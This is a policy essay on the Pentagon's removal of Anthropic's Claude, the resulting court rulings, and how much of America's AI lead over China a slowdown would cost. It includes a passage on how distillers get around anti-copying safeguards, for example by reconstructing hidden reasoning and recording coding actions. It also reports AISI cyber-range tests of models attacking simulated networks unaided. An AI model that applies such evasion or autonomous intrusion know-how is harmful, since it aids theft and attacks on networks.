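Amodei gave a different reason for each. On surveillance, he argued the law is out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but said today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

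The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department wanted neither use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. It objected to a company making the decision. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability. A commander who plans around a tool has to know beforehand that it will do the job. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on the basis of this operational uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic.

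If Parnell was right, the two limits did not hinder the military at the time. But policy can change, and in June Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon therefore had reason to avoid a contract that might later block something its own rules allowed, and Anthropic had reason not to rely on those rules staying the same.

Amodei maintained that the limits concerned broad areas of use and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described much wider limits. He said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays a CNBC interview. His description is hard to reconcile with Claude's use in Maven, which staff used to plan strikes on Iran.

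### A phase-out that kept moving

Amodei said on 26 February that officials had threatened to remove Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. The government normally reserves that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory because one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential. I don't think they are contradictory, because an untrustworthy supplier is most dangerous to a customer that cannot easily do without its product.

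The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. But the letter Anthropic received on 4 March covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

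The Iran campaign began on 28 February, one day after the ban, and US forces continued to use Claude in it. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, until the transition was complete.

On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered the removal of all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days. CBS News reports that her memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The memo allowed exemptions only for mission-critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

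Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies's 180 days on 2 September, but Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September. Davies had also removed a line calling Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. A federal judge had ruled for Anthropic a week earlier, so the extra four weeks were probably due more to the ruling than to any trouble replacing Claude.

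Meanwhile the Pentagon looked for alternatives. On 1 May it raised the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, Kane and Chaudhry report. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

In mid-July the Air Force told several of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing their Pentagon business. About a month later, the contractors learned that they did not have to do this immediately, though the outcome of the litigation could change that. ChinaTechNews's *US AI arms race* (2026) reports both events, citing The New York Times.

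It is still unclear how much the Pentagon uses Claude. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that nobody outside the Pentagon could tell whether it had found an adequate replacement. They cite reports that it was relying more on OpenAI but struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities," and also ruled out supply chain work and whatever Anthropic refuses to do. He did not rule out many other uses.

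### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the courts split. One law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, set aside the designation under that law because a company that enforces its contract terms in good faith is not sabotaging or subverting a system. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by acting from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim".

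The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law applies to a supplier's actions regardless of its motives.

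By then, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the Claude model already deployed, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited times when Claude had supposedly refused tasks for the government, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That worry is reasonable, but it also applies to the models that would replace Claude.

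Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials dislike. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* argues that the majority's reasoning could apply to an ordinary software company merely because the company can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

The second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*)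 predicted that the full court would take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

The litigation has produced little evidence about how much the armed forces depended on Claude. The best available measure would have been a system-by-system review of where the Pentagon used it, but Hegseth chose a "clean break" instead. The appeals court accepted that such a review would have been slow, costly and uncertain.

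### Why replacing a model takes months

Lock-in, the expense and difficulty of leaving a supplier, comes from everything built around a language model. The model itself is easy to replace in principle, because language models take in text and return text, and a programmer can point software at a different one in an afternoon.

Secret networks are the first obstacle. Before software can run on one, officials have to examine it and accept the security risk, a process called accreditation. These networks are not connected to the public internet, so a model also needs approved hardware inside the network and engineers with clearances to maintain it. When Trump announced the ban, Anthropic was the only frontier company accredited for the most secret networks. Nine weeks later, seven more had been accredited, so the process can move quickly when officials want it to. But Kane and Chaudhry point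 out that the Pentagon did not add evaluators, test facilities or legal staff to match. Some of the speed may therefore have come from less thorough checks.

The next obstacle is Maven. Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, as Toh and Mullins explain, so the Pentagon cannot simply rebuild it without Claude. Developers also write their instructions and surrounding software to suit how a particular model responds. For example, a tool may expect a list of coordinates in a fixed format. If a new model gives them in a paragraph, or omits an uncertain one, the next program in the chain fails. Somebody has to find such faults, rewrite the instructions and retest the whole workflow. This may be manageable, since Defense One reports that Palantir's software offered a choice of AI models before Claude reached the classified networks.

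Users have to adjust as well. In a March article that Toh and Mullins cite, Reuters reported that military users found dumping Claude "not so easy". People who work with a model every day learn which of its answers to check, and that knowledge doesn't carry over well to a new model. In a 2025 test that Kane and Chaudhry cite, frontier models made things up in 27% to 85% of short factual answers. Light checking that suits a model near the bottom of that range would be dangerous with one near the top.

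Contractors also have difficulty finding where they use Claude. It may be part of another company's software, or of an accounting tool that supports a defence contract only indirectly. Because it is unclear whether the ban covers such uses, a National Law Review article predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic products entirely.

The Pentagon has this trouble with ordinary software too. Toh and Mullins cite a Navy cloud system that the Navy can't move off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it. But the Pentagon has also replaced an important AI supplier before. When Google left Project Maven in 2018 after employee protests, Palantir quickly took over the work.

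A slow removal is therefore good evidence of lock-in, but it does little to show that Claude was better than its rivals, because an office that had built everything around a mediocre model would also need months to replace it.

### What the removal tested

The exceptions to the ban are more informative than the missed deadlines because officials made them for a particular ability. The NSA continued to test Anthropic's Mythos. According to *US AI arms race*, a senior official who had recently left government likened giving it up completely to "unilateral disarmament", a phrase the Pentagon's AI chief also used against a slowdown. Michael, who defended the ban throughout, told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch flaws.

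The appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from civilian agencies. Anthropic has now made Mythos 5.2 available to vetted cyber teams across the American public sector through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. Anthropic has not said how serious the flaws were or how many the participants fixed. Booz Allen, a consulting firm in the pilot, said one analyst had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. These claims come from a seller and its partner, but they fit the government's behaviour. The government was willing to replace Claude for staff work, where several companies sell similar products, but much less willing to lose the model its own specialists considered unusually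 good at finding flaws.

The armed forces never went without a frontier model, though. Claude stayed in use during the Iran campaign, competitors arrived in May, and Anthropic cooperated with the transition. So we cannot tell from this episode how well Maven's users would have managed without a language model. The number of exemptions Davies granted, and the work each one covered, would be better evidence.

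The ban is an even less direct test of a slowdown, which would leave existing models running. Nobody would have to accredit a replacement, rewrite instructions or retrain users, so a slowdown would disrupt operations already under way less than the ban did. If American forces could cope with the ban in the middle of a war, they could probably cope with a late upgrade.

But the ban applied to one company while its competitors kept improving. A slowdown would hold back all eight vendors, so the Pentagon could not replace a delayed model with a better one from another American company. The harm to national security would depend on what the delayed models would have added and what China fielded in the meantime, and the dispute over Claude provided no measure of either.

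### The rule against switching systems off

Trump responded to the dispute with a clause in NSPM-11, the memorandum on military AI that he signed in June. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. No one may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. They can grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, since some suppliers may be too useful to drop at once, but they must report each waiver to the White House within 30 days.

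A contract can make it illegal for a company to switch off a model, but the company still has the "capability" to do so if the model runs on its own servers. To remove that capability, the government would have to hold a copy of the model's parameters on hardware it controls and block every update until its own staff had approved it. The government dropped its claim about altering the deployed version of Claude, which suggests that this deployment was already fairly close to that standard.

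The clause would therefore have done little to prevent the dispute. Anthropic had put its limits into contracts and training before anyone used the model, and it did not threaten to turn Claude off. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, distinguishes control of a deployed system from what the system may lawfully do. He thinks the clause gives the government control but leaves open who sets the lawful limits, and he wants Congress to set them.

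Changing suppliers does not settle the dispute over limits on how the Pentagon uses AI. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from staff and the public, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

The dependence also remains. A company that cannot disable its current model can still decline to sell the next one, or stop sending engineers to fix the one in use. Nguyen describes the government as a customer for technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Buying from several vendors, which Trump also ordered, protects against losing any one of them, but shutting out a leading company weakens that protection. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing such a company's talent and technology.

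The clause would not prevent pacing, because postponing a new model does not disable the existing one. The clause would help keep existing military systems running in the meantime. Toh and Mullins want the government to go further by rebuilding its own ability to develop and maintain AI infrastructure, starting with the data systems that feed military models, even if this causes some inefficiency. That would make it easier to replace Claude, or Palantir, the next time. The Pentagon would still have to wait for a commercial company to train the next frontier model, unless it was willing to pay for one itself.

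## How much of the American lead a slowdown would cost

How much of its lead the United States would lose in a slowdown depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and how fast they would keep advancing. Several groups have measured the gap, but the rate of Chinese progress is harder to predict because it depends partly on the American models that a slowdown would delay.

### How far behind China is

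Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many standard tests into one score. It measures the gap as the time between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to match it. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Some of that variation comes from release schedules. Companies launch models every few weeks or months, so the measured gap shrinks suddenly when a Chinese company launches one and grows again with the next American launch.

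David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, similarly put the lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same article cites Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. Both can be right, because a Chinese model may score about as well as an American one that came out months earlier.

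The true lead is probably longer than Epoch's figure, which relies on public release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months, for a lead of about nine months. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu, thinks the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models.

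Nearly all of these figures measure how long ago American models were only as good as China's best are now. As the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, anyone planning a slowdown needs a forecast of how long China would take to reach today's American level. That time depends on where Chinese abilities come from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar routes. The larger the American contribution, the more an American slowdown would slow China too.

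### What the compute ratios count

The United States leads mainly because it has more chips. Estimates of that advantage range from 3.5 to 1 up to 50 to 1, because they count different things:

- *Nine to one* compares all the AI compute in the two countries, including chips that serve customers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses this figure in an analysis for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of just over six to one.
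- *Sixteen to one* compares the leading American AI companies with Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP, the think tank that also proposed limits on automated research, starts from this figure.
- *Three and a half to one* compares one leading American company with one Chinese counterpart. Parrack uses it to estimate research speed.
- *Fifty to one* compares how much AI computing power each country produces, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covers AI policy. China narrows this gap by buying, smuggling and renting American chips, which the charity expects to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027.

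The ratio between single companies is much smaller than the national one because several American companies divide the American total. Each runs its own experiments, and they often repeat one another's work. The 3.5-to-1 and 16-to-1 figures are harder to reconcile, unless one or two companies hold most of China's compute. 80,000 Hours also describes the 16-fold advantage as being between the two countries, so published accounts differ on exactly what it covers.

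### Converting chips into months

IFP's estimate, as ChinaTalk describes it, turns the compute advantage into time:

1. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones.
2. Given how much models have improved with more compute in the past, that advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.
3. Distillation gives about 6.5 of those months back to China.
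4. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch measured.

These numbers also imply how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months (13 ÷ 4). 80,000 Hours reports that distillation helps China as much as having four times as many chips would. Four-fold is two doublings, or 6.5 months, which matches IFP's own arithmetic.

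Halving American research compute would therefore cost about 3.25 months of lead, and deeper cuts would cost more:

| Share of research compute that companies keep | Doublings lost | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.03 | About three days |
| 50% | 1 | 3.25 months |
| 25% | 2 | 6.5 months |
| 10% | 3.3 | Almost 11 months |

Ordinary safety rules belong in the top row. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the demands safety advocates were making would use up perhaps 1–2% of the American compute advantage. At IFP's rate, that is one to three days.

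A strict version of pacing would cause a much longer delay. A company that now uses half its compute to make models more capable would have to cut that share tenfold to meet AI Futures Project's 5% limit. The resulting delay would be almost 11 months, which is longer than the whole measured American lead.

This calculation assumes that each doubling is worth the same amount of time, that Chinese companies divide their compute between research and customers in roughly the same way as American ones, and that compute keeps growing at similar rates in both countries. It also leaves China's gains from copying unchanged, although a slower American frontier would give China less to copy.

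Data on how quickly followers can catch up offer a rough check on the 13 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with AI risk, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the data are averaged. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could then match a given model after 12 months at the slower rate, or about eight at the faster one. So 13 months is plausible but may be too long. The comparison is loose, because the estimates are for the compute used in single training runs, and some of the improvement may come from copying.

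### How much China gains from copying

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. Besides distilling American models, Chinese companies can adopt or steal methods that American companies have already proved, or hire people who know them. They can also save money for other uses by waiting, because American companies pay a premium for the newest training data and practice tasks, and suppliers often sell the same material much more cheaply a few months later.

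A follower saves so much because most research compute goes into finding out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, the generation of training data and other research. A competitor that knows which experiments succeeded can skip many of the failures. The estimate covers one company in one year, so the share may differ for other companies or years.

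Chinese companies distill American models on a large scale. Anthropic found that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article puts the American lead at three to six months and cites an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft that it could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's result. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of Chinese AI strategy, "not merely a supplement".

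The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can freely distill the Chinese one. Generating the training data on American servers also frees Chinese developers' own chips for other work.

Some people who build models think this account overstates the benefits of distillation. Drawing on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that distills models, beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly give a model a good start. He says the big gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems that software can check and training strengthens whatever worked. China also has plenty of experts who could write training data, and he suspects that its companies distill mainly because it is cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really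 matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as uneven. A company with no training programme for some skill can gain a lot quickly, but most distillation only helps clean up existing data.

The experimental evidence does not settle the matter. The Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples, and IFP appears to have used the same family of experiments to calibrate its estimate. The examples came from DeepSeek's own strongest model, so the experiment shows that a weak model can learn a great deal cheaply from a strong one. It is much weaker evidence of how far a model already near the frontier can get by copying one slightly ahead of it. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months could therefore be too high for distillation alone, though ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of drafting together are worth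 somewhat more.

American companies' new defences against distillation are a rough test of how much it helps Chinese developers. Anthropic says its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says that testers' success rate at extracting its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation is worth 6.5 months and these defences hold, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen towards 13 months. That would be near the bottom of the 12-to-24-month range that Anthropic hoped to reach by stopping both distillation and chip smuggling.

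The gap seems to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that it could reach nine months. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which observers expected that month, is late. But the United States also tightened its chip rules in November, so it is unclear how much of the delay the defences caused.

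Chinese developers may get around safeguards against copying American models. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect, according to ChinaTalk, because Claude's instructions to edit files and run tests have to reach the programmer's computer. A developer trying to copy Claude can record those actions, run the code to check it, and train on whatever works.

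### Limiting compute or delaying releases

ChinaTalk uses this dependence to compare two kinds of slowdown. If the United States limited research compute or the use of AI to automate research, ChinaTalk expects it to lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all. Giving up a large share of compute delays progress less than one might expect, and Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to copy.

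IFP's numbers support this for moderate cuts. If the American lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk estimates when it includes unreleased models, halving research compute would leave almost six months. Cutting compute to a quarter would leave two and a half months, and cutting it to a tenth would put China ahead unless China lost much of what it gains from copying.

China would not catch up immediately even if American AI development stopped completely. At its present speed, it would need about seven months to match today's best public American models. If it could copy nothing more from the United States and had to rely on its own compute, it would need about 13 months, judging by IFP's figures. The actual time would probably fall between the two, because China could keep distilling existing American models but would learn less from them as it caught up. Even 13 months would cover only the low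 end of the one to two years that Amodei wants.

ChinaTalk concludes that delaying the release of finished models would probably preserve the true American lead and might widen it. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and would normally sell it at once, and copying saves Chinese developers six months. If the company holds the model until July, Chinese developers can't start copying it until then, while the company can already use it to build the next one. Release delays could also accompany a compute limit and make up for part of the lead lost to the limit.

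However, delays only block copying that depends on public access, not leaks through spies, departing employees or gossip. They would also help less if the new defences against distillation work, because there would be less copying to prevent. American companies would lose sales during a delay, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of their customers would go to Chinese competitors.

### Slowing down while still matching China

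Parrack starts from research speed instead of the present lead. He estimates that an American company with 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese rival, and equally capable models, would do research about 1.9 times as fast. Speed rises more slowly than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. His figures roughly fit a rule in which speed grows with the square root of compute (√3.5 is 1.87), so four times the compute would double the speed.

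On that basis, the American company could match its rival's speed with about 29% of its compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the other 71% for safety, security and customers. If it instead gave research twice as much compute as its rival does, or 57% of its total, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and slowly extend its lead, with 43% left over. Parrack therefore thinks the United States has room to pace its AI development, because its lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research.

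In IFP's method, a compute advantage puts a country a fixed number of months ahead, while in Parrack's it makes the country faster, so the gap keeps growing. For a one-year slowdown, the two methods give almost the same answer. By Parrack's method, halving a company's research compute would reduce its speed to about 71% of its former level (1 ÷ √2), so in 12 months it would make 8.5 months of progress and lose 3.5, compared with a loss of 3.25 months by IFP's method. After two years, the loss would be seven months by Parrack's method but still 3.25 by IFP's. A long slowdown is therefore much riskier if compute mainly affects the speed of research.

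If American companies had been working 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, then under Parrack's formula alone the American lead would have grown by more than five months a year. It has instead stayed around seven months on average since 2023. Copying could explain the difference. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because more chips will then mean more artificial researchers. But if China can keep copying the results, faster research will not necessarily widen the American lead. His plan needs strong protection against copying, and he accepts that without it the lead is "functionally illusory".

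Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow development at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of this. Avoiding such delays could offset a mild slowdown, but hardly the loss of three-quarters of a company's research compute.

### If China pools its chips

China's government could order its companies to pool their chips in one project, which would shrink the 3.5-to-1 advantage of a single American company. AI Futures Project estimates that a pooled Chinese effort would have about 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15–20% for the leading American project. By Parrack's formula, an advantage of 1.5 or 2 to 1 would make the American project only 20–40% faster. It could give up between a third and a half of its research compute before China matched its speed, compared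 with 71% against a single Chinese company.

Pooling would be difficult because the chips are in different places and come from different makers, and training a large model requires them to exchange data constantly. Huawei's newest system for connecting chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. A national project would also take chips away from the Chinese companies that need them to serve customers. The United States could respond by pooling its own compute, which would restore the national ratio of nine to one, but its companies compete fiercely and would need an antitrust waiver.

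### If export controls fail

The compute ratios above depend on American controls continuing to work at least as well as they have so far. By IFP's arithmetic, if China doubled its compute while American compute stayed the same, the United States would lose 3.25 months of its lead, as much as if it halved its own research compute.

On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls with a rule on the remote access that Anthropic had complained about in May. Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Rented compute makes up about a fifth of China's supply and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. ChinaTalk estimates that every ten percentage points of this rented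 compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop roughly half of the rented compute to gain the six months in the title.

Those months measure the lead in compute, not in ability. If China lost a third of its frontier compute today, the American compute advantage would grow by half. By IFP's arithmetic, that would add only about two months to the lead. ChinaTalk's figure is larger partly because it counts only chips and leaves out the better methods that help developers make up for a shortage. It is also a projection for 2028, by which time Chinese companies would otherwise have rented many more chips.

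The rule could hurt individual companies. According to Lin, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* predicts that smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot will suffer more than Alibaba or Tencent, which have stockpiled Nvidia chips and have other income.

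Enforcement is still doubtful. The rule exempts compute that Chinese companies use only to recommend content to users, and officials will have to decide how to check that. ChinaTalk also warns that Trump's support for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could weaken enforcement. Middlemen might instead lease compute in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that American officials have claimed DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are banned in China.

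Over a longer period, China could build its own supply of chips. AI Futures Project expects SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to still be behind in 2027 and 2028 because it lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. A slowdown of a year or two would probably end before China solved this problem, but during a decade-long slowdown China might solve it, and the United States could lose the compute advantage that lets it slow down without giving up too much of its lead.

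### If spies steal the models

A spy who copies a model's parameters gets all of its abilities at once. Parrack argues that frontier companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government and will probably need official help. Theft would do more lasting damage during a slowdown. A stolen model soon falls behind when American companies release a better one every few months, but if they stopped for a year, it would remain as good as theirs for that whole year.

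Parrack draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger, because slower research would give companies time to improve their security. He is right if they use the time that way, so a slowdown should probably begin with security requirements. Someone who stole a model's parameters would also still need the chips to run it for millions of users and the knowledge to build its successor.

### If Chinese companies innovate on their own

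Chinese developers already invent new methods. Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in written testimony that efficiency is much more central to research in China than in the United States, largely because chips are scarce there. Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, stores its parameters as very short numbers to save memory. If the shortage makes Chinese companies more inventive than American ones, they might not need American models for long.

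Epoch AI concludes that companies with little compute probably can't keep up with the frontier through their own discoveries and knowledge that leaks from richer competitors. Finding better methods takes experiments, and companies with more chips can run more of them. American companies can also adopt Chinese discoveries, since Chinese developers publish many of their models.

Dependence on copying makes it harder to take the lead. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that distillation could keep closing the gap but that surpassing the leader that way would be difficult. This suggests that an American slowdown would bring China close to the frontier sooner than it would take China past it. Strong defences against distillation could also backfire in the long run by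 pushing Chinese companies to develop their own methods.

### If early months are worth more

In all of these estimates, every month of lead counts the same, but automated research could change that. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when its models become good enough to double the speed of research. For the next six months, it advances at double speed while China continues at the old speed. By the time China reaches the same point, the United States is 12 months ahead in ability, measured at the old speed. If a slowdown had already cut its lead to three months, it would end up only six months ahead, so the three months lost early would have become a six-month loss in ability.

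AI Futures Project expects a crucial period for this kind of acceleration in 2027 and 2028. If that is right, slowing down shortly before then would give up an especially large share of the American lead. But the extra months may also be most useful for safety then, because researchers could study very capable models before those models began to build their successors. The US would lose less of its lead if American companies slowed down after reaching the threshold and kept a speed advantage over China, as Parrack's plan would allow. Officials might still object. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead will feel large enough.

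The estimates below answer different questions, so the months in one row are not always comparable with those in another.

| Author | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Compares when American and Chinese models reached the same test scores | Lead of seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 | Uses public release dates |
| ChinaTalk, present lead | Adds time for unreleased American models | Lead of about nine months | The extra two months are one writer's judgement |
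| IFP | Converts a 16-fold compute advantage into time and subtracts the effect of distillation | 13 months without distillation, 6.5 with it | Little direct evidence on distillation at the frontier |
| Khan, in the Hindustan Times | Expert estimate | Gap could almost double without distillation | Starts from an uncertain gap of three to six months |
| Arithmetic from IFP's figures | Values each doubling of compute at 3.25 months | Halving research compute costs 3.25 months | Treats the loss as permanent but not growing |
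| ChinaTalk, compute limits | Combines the compute advantage with China's dependence on American progress | The United States loses part of its lead but probably not all | Very deep cuts could still erase the lead |
| ChinaTalk, release delays | Estimates what China loses when it has to wait for models to copy | True lead holds or grows | Does not stop theft or leaks |
| Parrack | Treats research speed as roughly the square root of compute | A 3.5-fold advantage gives 1.9 times the speed | Fails if China can keep copying the results |
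| AI Futures Project | Compares pooled Chinese compute with the leading American project | American advantage of 1.5 or 2 to 1 | Depends on how well export controls work |
| ChinaTalk, rental rule | Models China's future chip supply | A little over a month of delay for each tenth of rented compute stopped | Measures chips, not ability, and depends on enforcement |

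## Whether a lead of months becomes a military advantage

The military value of a six-month lead depends on how much the difference between today's best model and one from six months ago matters for a particular job. It matters very little in office work but can matter a great deal to someone trying to break into a well-protected network. In British government tests published on 1 December 2026, a model that OpenAI released in July failed every attempt at a task that the company's September model completed every time.

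### Testing models on simulated networks

Those tests come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates frontier models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and a computer loaded with hacking tools. It has to explore the network, exploit a flaw to get into one machine, steal passwords that open others, and copy data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

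In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, two months older, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs. The newer version also finished three of ten runs on Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs power stations and pumps.

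These networks were easy targets because they had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

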